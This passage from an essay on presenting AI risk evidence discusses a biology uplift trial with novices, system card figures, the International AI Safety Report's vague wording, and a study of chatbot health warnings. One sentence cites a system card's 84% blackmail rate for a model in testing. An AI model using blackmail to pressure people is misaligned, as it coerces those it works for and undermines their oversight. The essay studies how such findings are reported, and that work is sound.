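| Molecular cloning | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 3 fewer | 15 fewer to 9 more |
| Virus production | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 6 more | 5 fewer to 18 more |

The second part would give the conditions and the strength of the conclusions, using the IPCC's words with numbers attached.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who took part? | Beginners, mostly undergraduates, working without a teacher |
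| Which AI did they use? | Leading models of mid-2025, with safety filters off |
| What did the trial leave out? | Experts, newer models, obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the tasks into one project |
| Does AI help with a typical task? | Likely (66–100%); the researchers' model gives 85.5% |
| Does it multiply success on a typical task by more than 2.6? | Very unlikely (0–10%); the model gives about 2.5% |
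| How strong is the evidence? | Sound design, but only nine people completed the core tasks |

The box shows why both opening sentences are defensible. The first row shows no advantage for AI, the second and fourth lean towards a benefit, and every range includes zero. Neither headline mentions the trial's most useful finding for policy, which is that very large uplift was improbable for beginners using these models (fifth line of the second table).

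The box still involves emphasis framing, because someone has to choose and order the rows. Leaving out the individual tasks would make AI look useless, and leading with cell culture would make it look helpful. Nobody has tested this box on readers, and the trials of drug boxes can't show that it would work as well. Those boxes compared drugs that had known benefits, whereas a table in which every range includes zero may leave readers unsure what to conclude. Their uncertainty would be a fair response to the trial, but it would frustrate an official who has to set a rule.

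### What AI safety reports provide now

System cards sometimes give readers enough data to calculate both the absolute and the relative difference. In Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, experts planning a catastrophic biological scenario scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. AI was therefore associated with a gain of 0.27, or a score 1.7 times as high. Either figure would sound more alarming if the card had not also reported that even the best plans were not fully viable. But developers decide case by case what to include, and the Claude Opus 4 card gave its 84% blackmail rate without the number of runs.

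The most authoritative summary for governments relies more on words. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because tests "could not rule out the possibility" that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The sentence accurately explains the companies' caution, but it gives no probability and doesn't define "meaningfully", and almost any small study would leave the possibility open. The biology trial's results, published two weeks later, could not rule it out either.

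The report's opening summary also calls it "plausible" that AI progress by 2030 could slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Because the same word covers all three outcomes, it does not help a minister decide which to prepare for first. If the writers used the IPCC's scale, they would have to rank them. Bengio and colleagues have some reason for caution, since numbers can imply more knowledge than anyone has. They also drew on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute to make the scenarios more specific.

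An October 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), came closer to the risk scientists' advice by calling the evidence on biological weapons "limited and contested". But it also reported that language models could solve laboratory problems in virology better than 94% of the experts tested. Chan and colleagues give the scores from the same test. The best model answered 43.8% of questions correctly and virologists answered 22.1% correctly in their own specialties, so a model can beat nearly every expert and still get more than half the answers wrong. A minister who hears only the 94% figure will probably think the model is far more reliable than a minister who hears the scores would.

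Wilson and colleagues have proposed an AI Risk Report Card that would present a risk's consequences and the uncertainty about them. They acknowledge that researchers still need to test whether it helps readers. As in the drug trials, a test could give people the same finding as either a paragraph or a card, then ask them how large the effect was.

### Warnings for people who use chatbots

Officials read safety reports to judge a risk, but most people see warnings about AI while using it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested such warnings on 500 American adults. All of them viewed the same five conversations between a person and a chatbot on health topics such as diabetes and loneliness. A comparison group of 116 saw only the standard line that AI can make mistakes. The other 384 first worked through cards that explained particular risks with examples.

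The cards reduced average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Cards about health risks reduced it more than cards about general risks. Confidence in deciding when to rely on AI did not differ significantly, averaging 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them.

This null result is more informative than the one in the biology trial. The 95% interval for the effect on confidence runs from a fall of 0.35 standard deviations to a rise of 0.07, so the study rules out all but a tiny average improvement. Hong and colleagues' interval leaves room for large effects in both directions. Both results can be described as "no significant difference", so readers need the intervals to tell how much each study established.

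The averages combine effects that differed by person and by task. Without the cards, the people who knew least about how language models work trusted them most and felt surest about when to use them. The cards brought their trust closer to that of better-informed people. The better-informed people became more confident after reading the warnings. The cards made people less inclined to prefer AI over a search engine for medical questions, but not for companionship.

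Some participants drew conclusions the researchers had not intended. One took an example about privacy to mean that AI could retrieve a real person's medical records. Others dismissed the examples because their own chatbots gave better answers, which one attributed to a $20-a-month subscription. Many concluded that they should verify important information, but few said how.

The study measured how confident people felt, not how good their decisions were. Lower confidence might be an improvement for someone who was overconfident. The comparison group did not do the exercise, so some of the fall in trust may come from spending several minutes thinking about AI's failures, or from guessing what the researchers wanted to hear.

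Zhou and colleagues doubt that the formats from medicine transfer directly to chatbots. Calculating an absolute risk requires counting how often an action leads to harm, but people can ask a chatbot about anything, and nobody has reliable figures on how often its answers hurt them. A fact box is possible for the biology trial because the trial had 153 participants and a fixed definition of success. For everyday use, Zhou and colleagues suggest warnings that appear during a risky task and recommend a specific action, such as checking a professional source. They have not yet tested whether people who see such warnings make better decisions.
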